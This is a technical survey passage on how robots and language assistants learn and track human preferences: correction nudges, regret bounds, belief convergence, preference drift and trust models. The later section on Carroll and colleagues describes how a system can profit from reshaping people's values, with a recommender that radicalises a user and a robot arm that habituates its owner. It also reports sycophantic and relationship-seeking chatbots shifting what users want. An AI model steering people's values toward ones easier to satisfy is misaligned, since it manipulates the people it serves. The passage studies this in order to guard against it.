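Their method can fix only misjudged movements. After watching a failure, a person writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns it into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds the resulting nudge δ to the VLA's action:

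$$a_t^{\text{corrected}} = a_t + \delta_t$$

FLEX could turn a sentence into a lasting feature, but a nudge can't express "the other bowl" or explain how to fold a shirt.

When the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, its success at picking up and placing familiar objects fell to 10 out of 30 attempts in each of two tests. A one-sentence correction for each failing set of ten attempts, written in 40 to 80 seconds, raised both scores to 30 out of 30. Corrections also raised success with a new object from 2 to 24 out of 30. The robot never succeeded at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, with or without a correction.

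The nudge can also turn successes into failures. In simulation, the researchers normally replayed it only on attempts that had already failed, which fixed 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks. When they applied one correction to all 50 attempts at a microwave task, it fixed five of nine failures but caused eight of 41 successful attempts to fail. A robot that can't tell in advance which attempts will fail could therefore succeed less often with the nudge than without it.

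GPT-5 mini, a small language model, was given the same videos and fixed none of the failures in up to ten tries, so the person's sense of distance and timing seems to have mattered. But the researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, and ordinary users speaking to a robot may judge distances less well. The robot can also repeat the nudge only on the same task, and it needs a new sentence for each new task because it learns nothing from the old one.

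### Language assistants and live feedback

Language assistants also have difficulty retaining feedback. If a user asks for shorter answers, the next reply can be shorter because the request is in the context. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that this improvement disappears once the feedback leaves the context.

One solution is to keep the network's parameters fixed and store lessons in a memory, as the agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) do. After each task, they receive feedback, which is either a verdict of right or wrong or the correct answer. A lesson in memory can influence behavior as soon as the next task. The memory reflects a single user only if each user has a separate one.

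Changing the model itself takes longer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses stored conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. The method compares the model's original reply with what the model would have written if it had already seen the user's next message, and trains on the difference. This improved the model's scores on standard instruction-following tests, but the training used old conversations, so the people who complained saw no change. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a deployed model gathers experience, a server trains it, and the updated model goes back to users. A user's feedback can therefore change the model only after the current round ends, at the earliest. There seems to be no published figure for how long this takes with a widely used assistant.

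Training on many people's conversations also tends to average their preferences. If enough users ask for shorter answers, someone who likes long ones may get short ones too. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* tries to apply each lesson only to the kinds of task where the feedback supports it, since one message may contain several lessons or none. That could stop a comment about emails from changing how the model writes code, but two people may still want emails written differently. Models that learn from users' reactions may also learn to influence those reactions.

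An assistant can instead estimate what its current user wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends assistance games to conversation, where θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. The assistant decides whether a clarifying question is worth asking, and the answer can change what it does next without retraining. The tests used simulated users, but the assistant's internal model of the user differed from the simulator, so the users didn't always behave as it predicted.

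## Mathematical guarantees of convergence

Researchers often say that a learning robot's estimate converges, which can mean that the estimate stops changing, that it reaches the person's true value weights, or that the robot comes to behave nearly as well as if it knew those weights. The scouts' estimates stopped changing a quarter of the way through the game, when they were still far from the commander's true ranking. PFHDP's simulated people and robots came to agree on what the robot believed, but that belief could still be wrong.

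A robot can behave well without learning its owner's true weights. Suppose a robot arm carrying coffee has one feature for distance from a laptop and another for distance from a monitor. The two devices stand side by side, so both features always have the same value, φ. The owner's weights are 0.7 for the laptop and 0.1 for the monitor, but the arm has learned 0.4 for each. Both sets of weights give every path a score of 0.8φ, so the arm chooses the same paths its owner would. Corrections won't reveal the error until someone separates the two devices.

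Most proofs in this area therefore concern behaviour, which they measure by regret. If θ* stands for the true weights, ξ*ₜ for the best path in round t and ξₜ for the robot's path, the average regret over T rounds is

$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta^{*}\cdot\left(\Phi(\xi^{*}_t)-\Phi(\xi_t)\right)$$

The robot can't calculate its average regret because it doesn't know θ*, but a proof can still put an upper limit on it. Total regret, which is the same sum without the division by T, can grow forever even while the average falls to zero.

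### A guarantee from slight improvements

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) proved a guarantee of this kind for robot arms. In each round the robot proposes the path that scores highest under its current weights, and the user returns a somewhat better one. The robot then adds the difference in features to its weights, which is the coffee arm's update with a learning rate of 1.

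The user doesn't have to know the best path. On average, a correction only has to close some fraction κ of the gap between the proposed path ξ_r and the best one, less a shortfall εₜ:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\xi_h;\theta^*)] \geq R(\xi_r;\theta^*) + \kappa\left(R(\xi^*;\theta^*) - R(\xi_r;\theta^*)\right) - \varepsilon_t$$

If the proposed path is worth 2 and the best is worth 10, a κ of 0.25 with no shortfall means that corrections are worth at least 4 on average. Some of them can make the path worse. The theorem is then

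$$\mathbb{E}[\text{REG}_T] \leq \frac{2C\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{\kappa\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\kappa T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

where C is the greatest length the feature vector can have.

The proof tracks how well the learned weights θ line up with the true ones, and how long θ gets:

1. Each update raises θ*·θ by exactly the amount that the correction improved the path. After T rounds, θ*·θ therefore equals the total improvement.
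2. The robot proposed the path with the highest score under θ, so the correction can't score higher under θ. This means that an update adds at most 4C² to the squared length of θ, and after T rounds the length is at most 2C√T.
3. The product θ*·θ can't exceed the length of θ* times the length of θ, so the total improvement is at most 2C√T‖θ*‖.
4. Each correction closes at least κ of that round's regret, less the shortfall. Dividing the total improvement plus the shortfalls by κ therefore gives a limit on total regret, and dividing by T gives the theorem.

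If every correction were a large improvement, the total improvement would grow in proportion to T. But it can grow no faster than √T, so large improvements must become rare.

The maximum regret in one round is 2C‖θ*‖. The bound without shortfalls is 1/(κ√T) times that maximum. When κ is 0.5, the bound is 50% of the maximum after 16 rounds, 25% after 64 and 12.5% after 256, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. When κ is 0.1, the bound stays at or above 100% for the first 100 rounds, so it doesn't rule out any possible level of regret during them.

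Bias in the corrections does not average out as noise does. If every correction falls short by 0.05 and κ is 0.5, the second term stays at 0.1 however long the robot learns.

The theorem bounds only regret, although Jain and colleagues write that their learned score converges to the user's hidden one. The updates don't shrink over time, so the weights keep moving as long as the user makes corrections. Step 2 also assumes that the robot finds the best path under its weights. But Jain and colleagues' robots pick from a sample of paths, and a user who moves the arm by hand may create a higher-scoring path outside that sample.

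The theorem adapts one that Shivaswamy and Joachims wrote with search engines in mind, in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). They also tested whether ordinary behaviour supplies slight improvements. They used the clicks of 16 students to build new rankings of search results, which were better than the originals for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The guarantee depends heavily on the reward being a weighted sum of features. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) began with a more general analysis of corrections and derived a limit on total regret that grows in proportion to T, so average regret is not guaranteed to shrink. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum restored the √T rate.

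### A few corrections on real robots

Jain and colleagues tested the method on 35 household tasks with a PR2 and 16 grocery checkout tasks with a Baxter, both two-armed robots. The tasks included carrying water near a laptop and moving a knife near people. Experts rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the rating of each method's top choice by the rating of the best path available. These are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, starting from scratch:

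| Method | Groceries (Baxter) | Household (PR2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans a path without preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Follows hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learns, treating each correction as the best path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Learns, treating each correction as an improvement | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last two methods received the same kind of feedback, but the weaker one treated every correction as a perfect demonstration and so accumulated contradictory examples. On new checkout tasks, after about five corrections, the coactive method also overtook a learner trained on the experts' ratings.

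Five people then trained the Baxter and two trained the PR2, each until they were satisfied. A task took about three choices between displayed paths and two corrections to the arm's position, and averaged 5.5 minutes on the Baxter. With κ at 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that average regret after five rounds is below 89% of the maximum. The robots evidently learned much faster than this worst case, so the theorem is a poor guide to training time. The study is also weak evidence about individual preferences, because two of the five Baxter users rated paths trained by other people higher than their own.

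### Can total regret stay finite?

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no coactive learner can beat the √T rate in general. Their proof uses a new feature in every round, so what the learner finds out in one round never helps in a later one. An arm with three features soon runs out of new ones, and several papers from 2026 use this.

Three 2026 papers study a game in which the learner recommends one option from a menu and sees which option the person chooses. The menu can change every round. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose total regret is at most a constant times d, the number of features, however long the game lasts. An AI system found the main proof from a single prompt, and the researchers checked it. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026)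 lowers the limit to a constant times √d, which is the best possible in the worst case, up to the constant. But the constant was about two million, and the algorithm had no practical limit on its running time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then lowered the limit to 13√d with an efficient algorithm.

With three features, feature vectors and true weights no longer than 1, and people who always choose the best option, the limits on total regret are:

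| Rounds | Coactive learning | Cai and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 62 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 62 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 62 | 22 |

The loss in a single round is at most 2, so a total loss of 22 is equivalent to 11 completely wrong recommendations over the robot's lifetime.

The algorithm of Cai and colleagues tracks how much it has learned in each direction and takes shorter steps where it has learned more, much as Losey and O'Malley's arm did with its Kalman gain. With one feature, the steps shrink roughly as 1/t², so their total length is finite even if the algorithm runs forever.

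Total regret stays finite even if the person chooses imperfectly, as long as each choice is at least as good, by the person's own standards, as the learner's recommendation. Regret then measures how far the recommendation falls short of the person's choice. If each choice also closes a fraction κ of the gap between the recommendation and the best option, dividing the limit on total regret by κ gives a limit on the total shortfall from the best option. Choices worse than the recommendation raise the limit in proportion to how much worse they are in total. The guarantee of finite regret therefore fails if the person makes such mistakes at a steady rate, as most people presumably would.

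The learner can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a finite total, provided that the mistakes get small enough. It also doesn't have to find the true weights, which Cai and colleagues point out is impossible when different weights lead to the same choices. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) extends the guarantee of a finite total to rewards that a neural network computes. However, the limit on the total grows with the number of parameters, so it guarantees little for a network with millions of them.

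### Learning before the movement ends

Liu and Zhu's method, which learns from a single unfinished trajectory, also has a guarantee. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each observed action changes the weights by αₜ(Φ_seen − Φ_own), plus a term that pulls them towards the prior. Here αₜ is the step size, Φ_seen contains the features of the person's trajectory so far, completed using the learner's policy, and Φ_own contains the features of a whole trajectory that the learner predicts from the starting point.

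This resembles the coffee arm's update, but it uses the person's own movements instead of a correction. The predicted part of Φ_seen matters less as the real trajectory gets longer.

Liu and Zhu's regret doesn't measure lost reward. It measures how much worse the learner predicts the person's actions than the best fixed weights would have done in hindsight. The loss at step t is

$$L_t(\theta) = -\gamma^t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \frac{\lambda\gamma^t}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

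where π_θ is the policy that suits the weights θ, and θ̄ is the prior. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the pull towards the prior. For linear rewards, Liu and Zhu prove that regret grows no faster than log T.

With other rewards, the loss can have many separate valleys, and the guarantee is weaker and covers only local regret. Local regret is the sum, over T steps, of the squared slope of the average past loss at the learner's current weights. It grows no faster than √T log T, so the average squared slope goes to zero as T grows. However, the slope is zero at the bottom of any valley, including one that isn't the lowest.

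Both results are weaker than they look, because the factor γᵗ already shrinks the later losses. With γ = 0.9, the factors add up to 10 over an endless trajectory. If the loss before discounting is always between 0 and B, the total can't exceed 10B, even for a learner that never updates. A limit that grows with log T eventually becomes looser than 10B. Local regret has the same problem. If the slopes before discounting are bounded, the average discounted slope shrinks as 1/t whatever the learner does, and the squares of these averages add up to a finite number.

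The first 22 actions also carry 90% of the total weight when γ is 0.9, so the theorem provides little information about later predictions. It does give some reason to think that taking one quick step at a time won't make the loss grow uncontrollably.

The experiments are better evidence that the method learns quickly. Liu and Zhu trained the prior on 50 related tasks, then had the learner watch a simulated running robot trying to keep a particular speed. The learner performed about as well as the expert after 400 of the 1,000 steps. Without the prior, it needed more than 900 steps, and a version that compared only the movements so far never reached that level. In the simulation of a gunman, whose route took 140 steps, the learned policy reached the gunman's target every time once the learner had seen 80 of them.

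### When the robot's actions affect what it can learn

A robot that shares a task with a person can change what the person's actions reveal, whereas an observer has to learn from whatever the person does. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) illustrates this with a maze in which a person steers a cart towards three rewards whose locations the robot doesn't know. The robot can unlock two doors at a time. It commits to a plan for the doors before each attempt, so it effectively designs the maze and then observes the person's route.

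Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if a robot could create any maze-like environment and the person always responded perfectly, the person's response in one well-chosen environment would reveal the whole reward function, apart from its scale and a constant. Those can't be recovered because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change the person's choices. In the example of the laptop and the monitor, a robot that could move the monitor might soon find out which device its owner was protecting.

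Real robots can't rearrange the world so freely, so for them the paper offers an algorithm that picks one of the reward functions consistent with every response so far and acts as if it were true. Average regret goes to zero if the person always responds optimally, breaks ties at random and lets the robot see their full policy. The result also requires that, whenever a wrong reward function leads to a bad plan, at least one of the person's best responses to that plan is inconsistent with that function. Otherwise the robot could keep making the same mistake without seeing any evidence against it. The proof doesn't give a convergence rate.

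In simulations, the algorithm's regret fell well below that of a learner that observed the person in only one environment. When the simulated people made mistakes, a Bayesian version learned more from new environments than from extra data in the same environment.

### When a belief settles on the truth

For a robot that keeps a belief, the condition for finding the true weights is fairly simple. Each observation c multiplies the odds of the true weights θ* against a rival θ′ by P(c | θ*)/P(c | θ′). The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by the logarithm of this ratio, which on average is

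$$D_t = \sum_c P(c \mid \theta^*) \ln\frac{P(c \mid \theta^*)}{P(c \mid \theta')}$$

Dₜ is the KL divergence between the true hypothesis's prediction at step t and a rival's. Suppose the robot has finitely many hypotheses, one of them is true, and the amount any single observation can shift the odds between them is bounded. Then the robot's belief converges to the true hypothesis if the sum of Dₜ over time is infinite for every rival.

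In the first worked example of an update, an owner who wanted the mug low pushed with probability 0.881, and one who was content with its height pushed with probability 0.269. If the owner wants the mug low, Dₜ is 0.83, and after ten independent chances to push, the odds are typically about 4,000 to 1 in favour of that preference.

When the laptop and the monitor are side by side, Dₜ is zero in every round, so the robot's relative belief in weights with the same sum never changes. The robot can also stop getting evidence because it is doing well, as may have happened with the scouts.

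If the robot's model is wrong, as when the arm had no feature for the laptop, the belief generally settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the person's actual behavior, measured by average KL divergence. Suppose the owner wants the mug low but dislikes interrupting, so pushes only half the time. Each push raises the log-odds of "wants the mug low" by 1.19, and each missed chance lowers them by 1.81, for an average change of −0.31. After 20 chances, the odds are typically more than 500 to 1 that the owner is content. The robot would learn that the owner wants the mug low only if the owner pushed more than about 60% of the time.

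### When the person's values move

The guarantees so far all assume that the person's values stay fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the reward parameters θ as static in the assistance game, and Sakaue assumes a fixed utility. If the person changes their mind, what the robot learned earlier is evidence for values they no longer hold.

If the owner wants the mug low for ten chances to push and then stops caring, the robot's belief typically takes about eight more chances to return to even odds. If the change comes after 100 chances, it takes about 82. The algorithm of Cai and colleagues has a related weakness, because its steps can cover only a finite distance in total. They point out that an adversary could push the estimate too far off for honest answers to bring it back, and regret would then grow in proportion to T. A large enough change of mind could presumably do the same.

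Dynamic regret is a fairer standard when a person's weights change, because it compares each of the robot's choices with the best one under the weights at that moment. No learner can keep it low if the weights can jump anywhere in every round, so theorems have to assume a limit on the change. Some limit the number of switches, and others limit the path length, which is the total distance the weights move. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) reviews this work and finds comparatively little theory for learners that must infer a hidden objective from behaviour.

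*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning from corrections limits an agent's mistakes when a user's preferences change suddenly. The agent keeps a memory of each user's preferences, asks a question when it is unsure, and accepts corrections after it acts. Questions alone aren't enough, because an agent that is sure its user likes Coke won't ask. It keeps bringing Coke after the user has switched to Sprite, and its mistakes grow in proportion to T. If the agent updates its memory after the first error, it makes at most about one such mistake per switch.

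This assumes that one correction reveals the right answer and fixes the memory completely. Saying "I like Sprite now" might do that, but a push on the robot's arm shows only roughly which way the weights should move. The limit also helps little with gradual drift, because a preference that moves slightly every day counts as switching every day.

Other recent methods try to detect changes in preferences on their own. *PEARL* (2026) proves that when some of a system's many users change their preferences, policies that don't adapt have regret that grows in proportion to T, and no fixed rate of exploration is best for every user. Its method tracks the prediction error for each user, but relies on an outdated estimate of that error until the tracker responds. In *PREFER* (2026), a system that summarises product reviews followed a simulated user's changing interests with a lag. A version that chose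 its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, perhaps because it kept showing the user things it no longer predicted they would want.

A simpler remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Suppose the robot with the mug multiplies its log-odds by 0.9 before each new observation. It then recovers from the owner's change of mind after about six chances to push, even if it had been learning for years. But its belief can never reflect more than about ten observations' worth of evidence. If the owner had only a slight preference, so that each observation added 0.03 to the log-odds on average, the belief would level off at a probability of around 0.57.

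## Trust, changing preferences and influence over repeated interaction

A robot that gives old evidence less weight can track a person's changing values, but it still treats everything the person does as evidence about those values. People who work with a robot for a while also decide how far to trust it, and its behavior may influence what they want.

### A robot that can only give advice

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, studied trust and value learning together in a video game. A soldier searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen, and a drone reports the chance of a threat at each one. A robot adviser then recommends either sending an armoured robot in first or going straight in, and the player decides. Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, while a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses five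 points of health. The adviser has to learn w, the weight the player gives to health, with 1 − w being the weight on time.

The adviser also tracks the player's trust, t, which lies between 0 and 1. It represents t with a Beta distribution, a curve over that range whose average is S/(S + F). After each site it updates the two numbers:

$$S \leftarrow S + P\,v_s \qquad\qquad F \leftarrow F + (1-P)\,v_f$$

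P is 1 if the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the player's own weights, and 0 if it turned out worse. The numbers v_s and v_f set how strongly this player reacts to good and bad advice. With S = 6, F = 4, v_s = 1 and v_f = 2, average trust starts at 0.60 and rises to 0.64 after good advice or falls to 0.50 after bad advice.

Under this rule, recommending the armoured robot counts as bad advice whenever the site turns out to be empty, even if the recommendation was sensible beforehand. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that a very cautious adviser could therefore earn little trust, even from an equally cautious person.

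The model of the player's choices combines trust with values. With probability t, the player simply follows the advice. Otherwise the player ignores it and decides alone, and the noisy-choice model gives the recommended action a probability of q(w). This means that

$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,q(w) \qquad\qquad P(\text{reject}) = (1-t)\,(1-q(w))$$

After each choice, the adviser uses the matching probability to update its belief about w with Bayes' rule.

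### Disagreement or distrust?

Suppose the drone reports a 30% chance of a threat, but the adviser estimates 70% because it has information the player doesn't, as it did in the experiments. The adviser recommends the armoured robot. As in the simulations, an injury and a deployment each carry a 10-point penalty before weighting.

One player gives health a weight of 0.4 and believes the adviser's estimate of 70%. Deploying the armoured robot loses this player 6 points, and going straight in loses 2.8 on average, so the player rejects the advice to deploy it. Another player gives health a weight of 0.7 but doesn't trust the adviser, and uses the drone's estimate of 30% instead. Deploying now loses 3 points and going straight in loses 2.1 on average, so this player also rejects the advice. Had this player believed the 70% estimate, the average loss from going straight in would have been 4.9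 points, and the player would have accepted.

The adviser sees the same rejection in both cases, but it should change its recommendations for the player who cares more about time and give the distrustful player a reason to believe the 70%. An adviser that mistakes distrust for caring more about time will start telling someone who worries about injury to walk in unprotected, which is unlikely to restore that person's trust.

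The size of the adviser's error depends on whose information it uses to calculate q(w). Suppose the adviser starts with equal belief in the two weights, and the rationality coefficient is 1. If it assumes that the player used the adviser's figure of 70%, the rejection lowers its belief in the higher health weight from 0.5 to 0.12. If it uses the 30% that the player saw, its belief falls only to 0.42.

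Knowing how much the player trusts it helps the adviser less than one might expect. With the 30% figure, its belief in the higher health weight changes like this:

| The player's choice | Trust = 0.1 | Trust = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the armoured robot | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Rejects it | 0.42 | 0.42 |

An acceptance from a trusting player provides almost no evidence about their values, because that player would have accepted nearly anything. A rejection is equally informative at every level of trust t, because the factor 1 − t is the same for every w and cancels when the beliefs are normalized. The model assumes that distrustful people fall back on their own values, so it always treats a rejection as evidence about those values. This is reasonable only if the adviser knows what the player knew.

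The players rated their trust on a slider after every site, which few people would put up with at home. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot instead estimated trust from behaviour. The paper reports that these estimates closely matched people's own ratings, and that the robot could gain trust by asking for help with difficult tasks. But that robot was trying to improve the team's performance, and didn't have to learn the person's values from the same behaviour.

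### When personal adaptation helped

The experiments compared three advisers:

- The non-learner assumes that the player shares its own fixed weights.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the player's weights and uses them to predict trust and choices, but still recommends whatever its own weights favour.
- The adaptive learner estimates the player's weights and adopts them.

Every player completed three missions, one with each adviser, in varying orders. In the first study, 12 engineering students agreed significantly more often with the adaptive learner than with either of the other two, and reported more trust in it after the mission.

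Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, then tested how much the starting estimate matters. For 30 students, the adviser began with an informed prior, a distribution of weights learned from earlier players. For another 24, it began with every weight equally likely. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 1, and workload and performance are out of 100:

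| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior** | | | |
| Average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Agreements, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform prior** | | | |
| Average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Agreements, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
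| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner did significantly better on trust, agreement and workload. With the informed prior, none of the differences in the table was significant, and players said they would rely on the adaptive learner less than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

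People trusted a robot with a good starting estimate of their values at least as much as one that learned from scratch. Average trust was 0.73 for the non-learner with an informed prior and 0.65 for the adaptive learner with a uniform prior, although different people played in the two experiments. The informed prior suited these players because they resembled the earlier ones. All were students at the same university, and most people in this game care more about health than time. A prior like this would be less useful in a group with more varied values.

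The adaptive learner may also have been compared with weak baselines. With the penalties used in the simulations, an adviser that weights health and time equally never recommends the armoured robot, because the penalty for a guaranteed delay is always at least as large as the expected penalty for a possible injury. If the uniform-prior experiment used similar penalties, its two non-adaptive advisers told players to go in unprotected almost every time, although 23 of the town's 40 sites held gunmen.

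Team performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment, even though it was scored by each player's own stated weights. The players could see the drone's report and the average search times, so they made much the same decisions whatever the adviser recommended. The adaptive learner mostly learned to recommend what the players would have done anyway. That made the work feel easier and raised trust, but it is little evidence that the advice was good.

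Bhat and colleagues report results from the same 24 people again, so the papers aren't three independent confirmations. Their simulations add the finding that a mismatch in values lowers trust mainly when threats are common. That fits the scouts' low-risk game, where trust didn't differ between the groups of commanders. In a separate study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), people rated a robot as less trustworthy when it misjudged their attitude to risk, and their trust fell over time.

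### Why an estimate moves

Suppose an owner pushes the coffee arm down every morning for two weeks and then stops, although the arm still carries the mug a little high. The owner may always have wanted the mug at about this height, and the arm has only now learned that. The owner may instead have bought a sturdier mug and no longer mind the height, or have got used to how the arm moves and given up correcting it.

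The arm should keep its old evidence in the first case and discount it in the second. In the third, its own behaviour has changed the owner, and it isn't obvious that the owner's new tolerance should count as a preference. The record of pushes is the same in all three cases, so the arm would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the owner's explanation or the preferences of similar owners who have never lived with such an arm.

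Behaviour can also change while values stay the same. Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, had six blind people walk through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot, once a week for three weeks. When people blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot ask. This is how often they left it to the robot:

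| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A robot with a feature for noise might have found that P1's preference never changed, although he appeared to change his mind twice. Hata and colleagues explain that he liked to act for himself unless the surroundings were noisy or crowded, and the week 2 route was on a different floor. His percentages also seem to be based on only four interactions out of seven, then one out of eight. P2 said that she had tried speaking for herself but people didn't hear her. She had learned what worked, and may have wanted the same thing throughout.

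People also adapt to the robot. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and ten in a driving simulator each encounter an autonomous car 36 times. The car tried to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them, and predicted their responses with a fixed model. At first people often yielded, but by the end the online participants passed the car significantly more often and those in the simulator got significantly further. The rules for earning points had not changed, so a robot that inferred values from their driving might wrongly conclude that they had stopped caring about collisions.

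As a remedy, Sagheb and colleagues have the robot model how its actions will change the person's future strategy. In further studies with 11 and 20 people, robots that did this influenced people more consistently over more than 25 interactions. A home robot could use such a model to avoid misreading its owner, but the model would also help it steer the owner.

### When changing the person pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a system can have a reason to change people even if its designers only want to satisfy them. They extend the usual model of sequential decisions so that θ can change from step to step, partly because of what the system does. Many systems then in effect maximise

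$$U = R(s_1,a_1;\theta_1) + R(s_2,a_2;\theta_2) + \dots + R(s_H,a_H;\theta_H)$$

which scores each moment by the person's standards at that moment, over H steps. It seems reasonable to care about how satisfied people are at the time. But the system can raise this total either by serving the person's current values or by moving the person towards values that are easier to serve.

In the paper's example, a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His original self scores the first conspiracy-theory recommendation at −100, but his converted self scores each later one at 100. If doing nothing scores zero, converting him produces a higher total score within three steps.

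The same can happen with a mug. Suppose an owner values the low route at 1 point every morning. If the arm takes the faster high route, the owner scores it at −1 for ten mornings, then gets used to it and scores it at 2. Over 20 mornings, the low route earns 20 points and the high route 10. Over 60 mornings, the low route earns 60 and the high route 90. An arm that plans more than 30 mornings ahead will therefore keep taking the high route until its owner gets used to it. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a lasting change in the person allows a higher average reward than is possible without it, a long enough planning horizon makes the change optimal.

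Losey and colleagues' arm is fairly safe from this because it plans one delivery at a time. But a short horizon isn't a complete solution, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which attracts the user now and damages their trust later. A longer horizon would have revealed that damage.

### Remedies and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the one above. The other seven each have a cost:

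| What the system maximises | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Reward by the person's initial values | Holds people to values they may outgrow |
| Reward by their final values | Ignores any objection they had before they changed |
| Reward by the values they would have developed without the system | Rules out helping them to improve on those, and may still influence them |
| Reward at the time, with no influence on their values allowed | Often leaves the system doing almost nothing |
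| Reward from the next step only | Allows influence that works at once, such as clickbait |
| Reward by one set of values that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which values are correct |
| Only plans that every version of the person prefers to having no system | Often leaves only inaction |

A system that acts on a person's initial values can still influence that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that acted on his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

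The last objective in the table, which the paper calls ParetoUD, is the most cautious. In the mug example, suppose the owner who has got used to the high route still scores the low route at 1, and having no robot scores 0. Taking the low route every morning passes the test, because both versions of the owner prefer it to having no robot. Taking the high route every morning fails, because the original owner would rather have no robot. Taking the high route on half the mornings also passes, because the original owner's gains and losses cancel out. The test therefore guarantees that no version of the person would consider the robot worse than having none, but it still allows plans that often annoy the person. For Bob, only doing nothing passes.

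These examples are small and assume that the designer already knows every version of the person and what causes the change from one to another. A real robot would have to learn that too. The argument shows what such objectives reward, but not that any robot has learned to exploit them.

### Evidence that systems change what people want

*Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that a robot that adapts to a person's preferences will also change those preferences, because it changes what the person does, and people form new preferences from their own behaviour. The best evidence for a similar effect comes from chatbots.

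In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Talking to the AI for five minutes made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had wanted a person. Because the assignment was random, the conversations must have caused the shift. The researchers also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people had short daily conversations. Preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

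Two other studies suggest the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly assigned people to models that sought or avoided a relationship with them, to varying degrees, over 20 daily sessions. The effects depended on both how strongly the models did this and the amount of exposure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and found the effect described in its title.

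These people changed their minds about whom to talk to, which is some way from the relative weights of speed and care. Still, a few minutes a day was enough, and a household robot might be around for years. Studies of robots have been much shorter:

| Study | What people used | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Bhat and Shi | Robot adviser in a game | Three missions of up to 25 minutes |
| Sagheb and colleagues, first study | Autonomous car in a simulation | 36 short interactions |
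| Hata and colleagues | Guide robot in a museum | Three weekly sessions of about two hours |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Chatbot | 12 sessions in three weeks |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Chatbot | 20 daily sessions |
| Shi and colleagues, longest study | Chatbot | 28 days |

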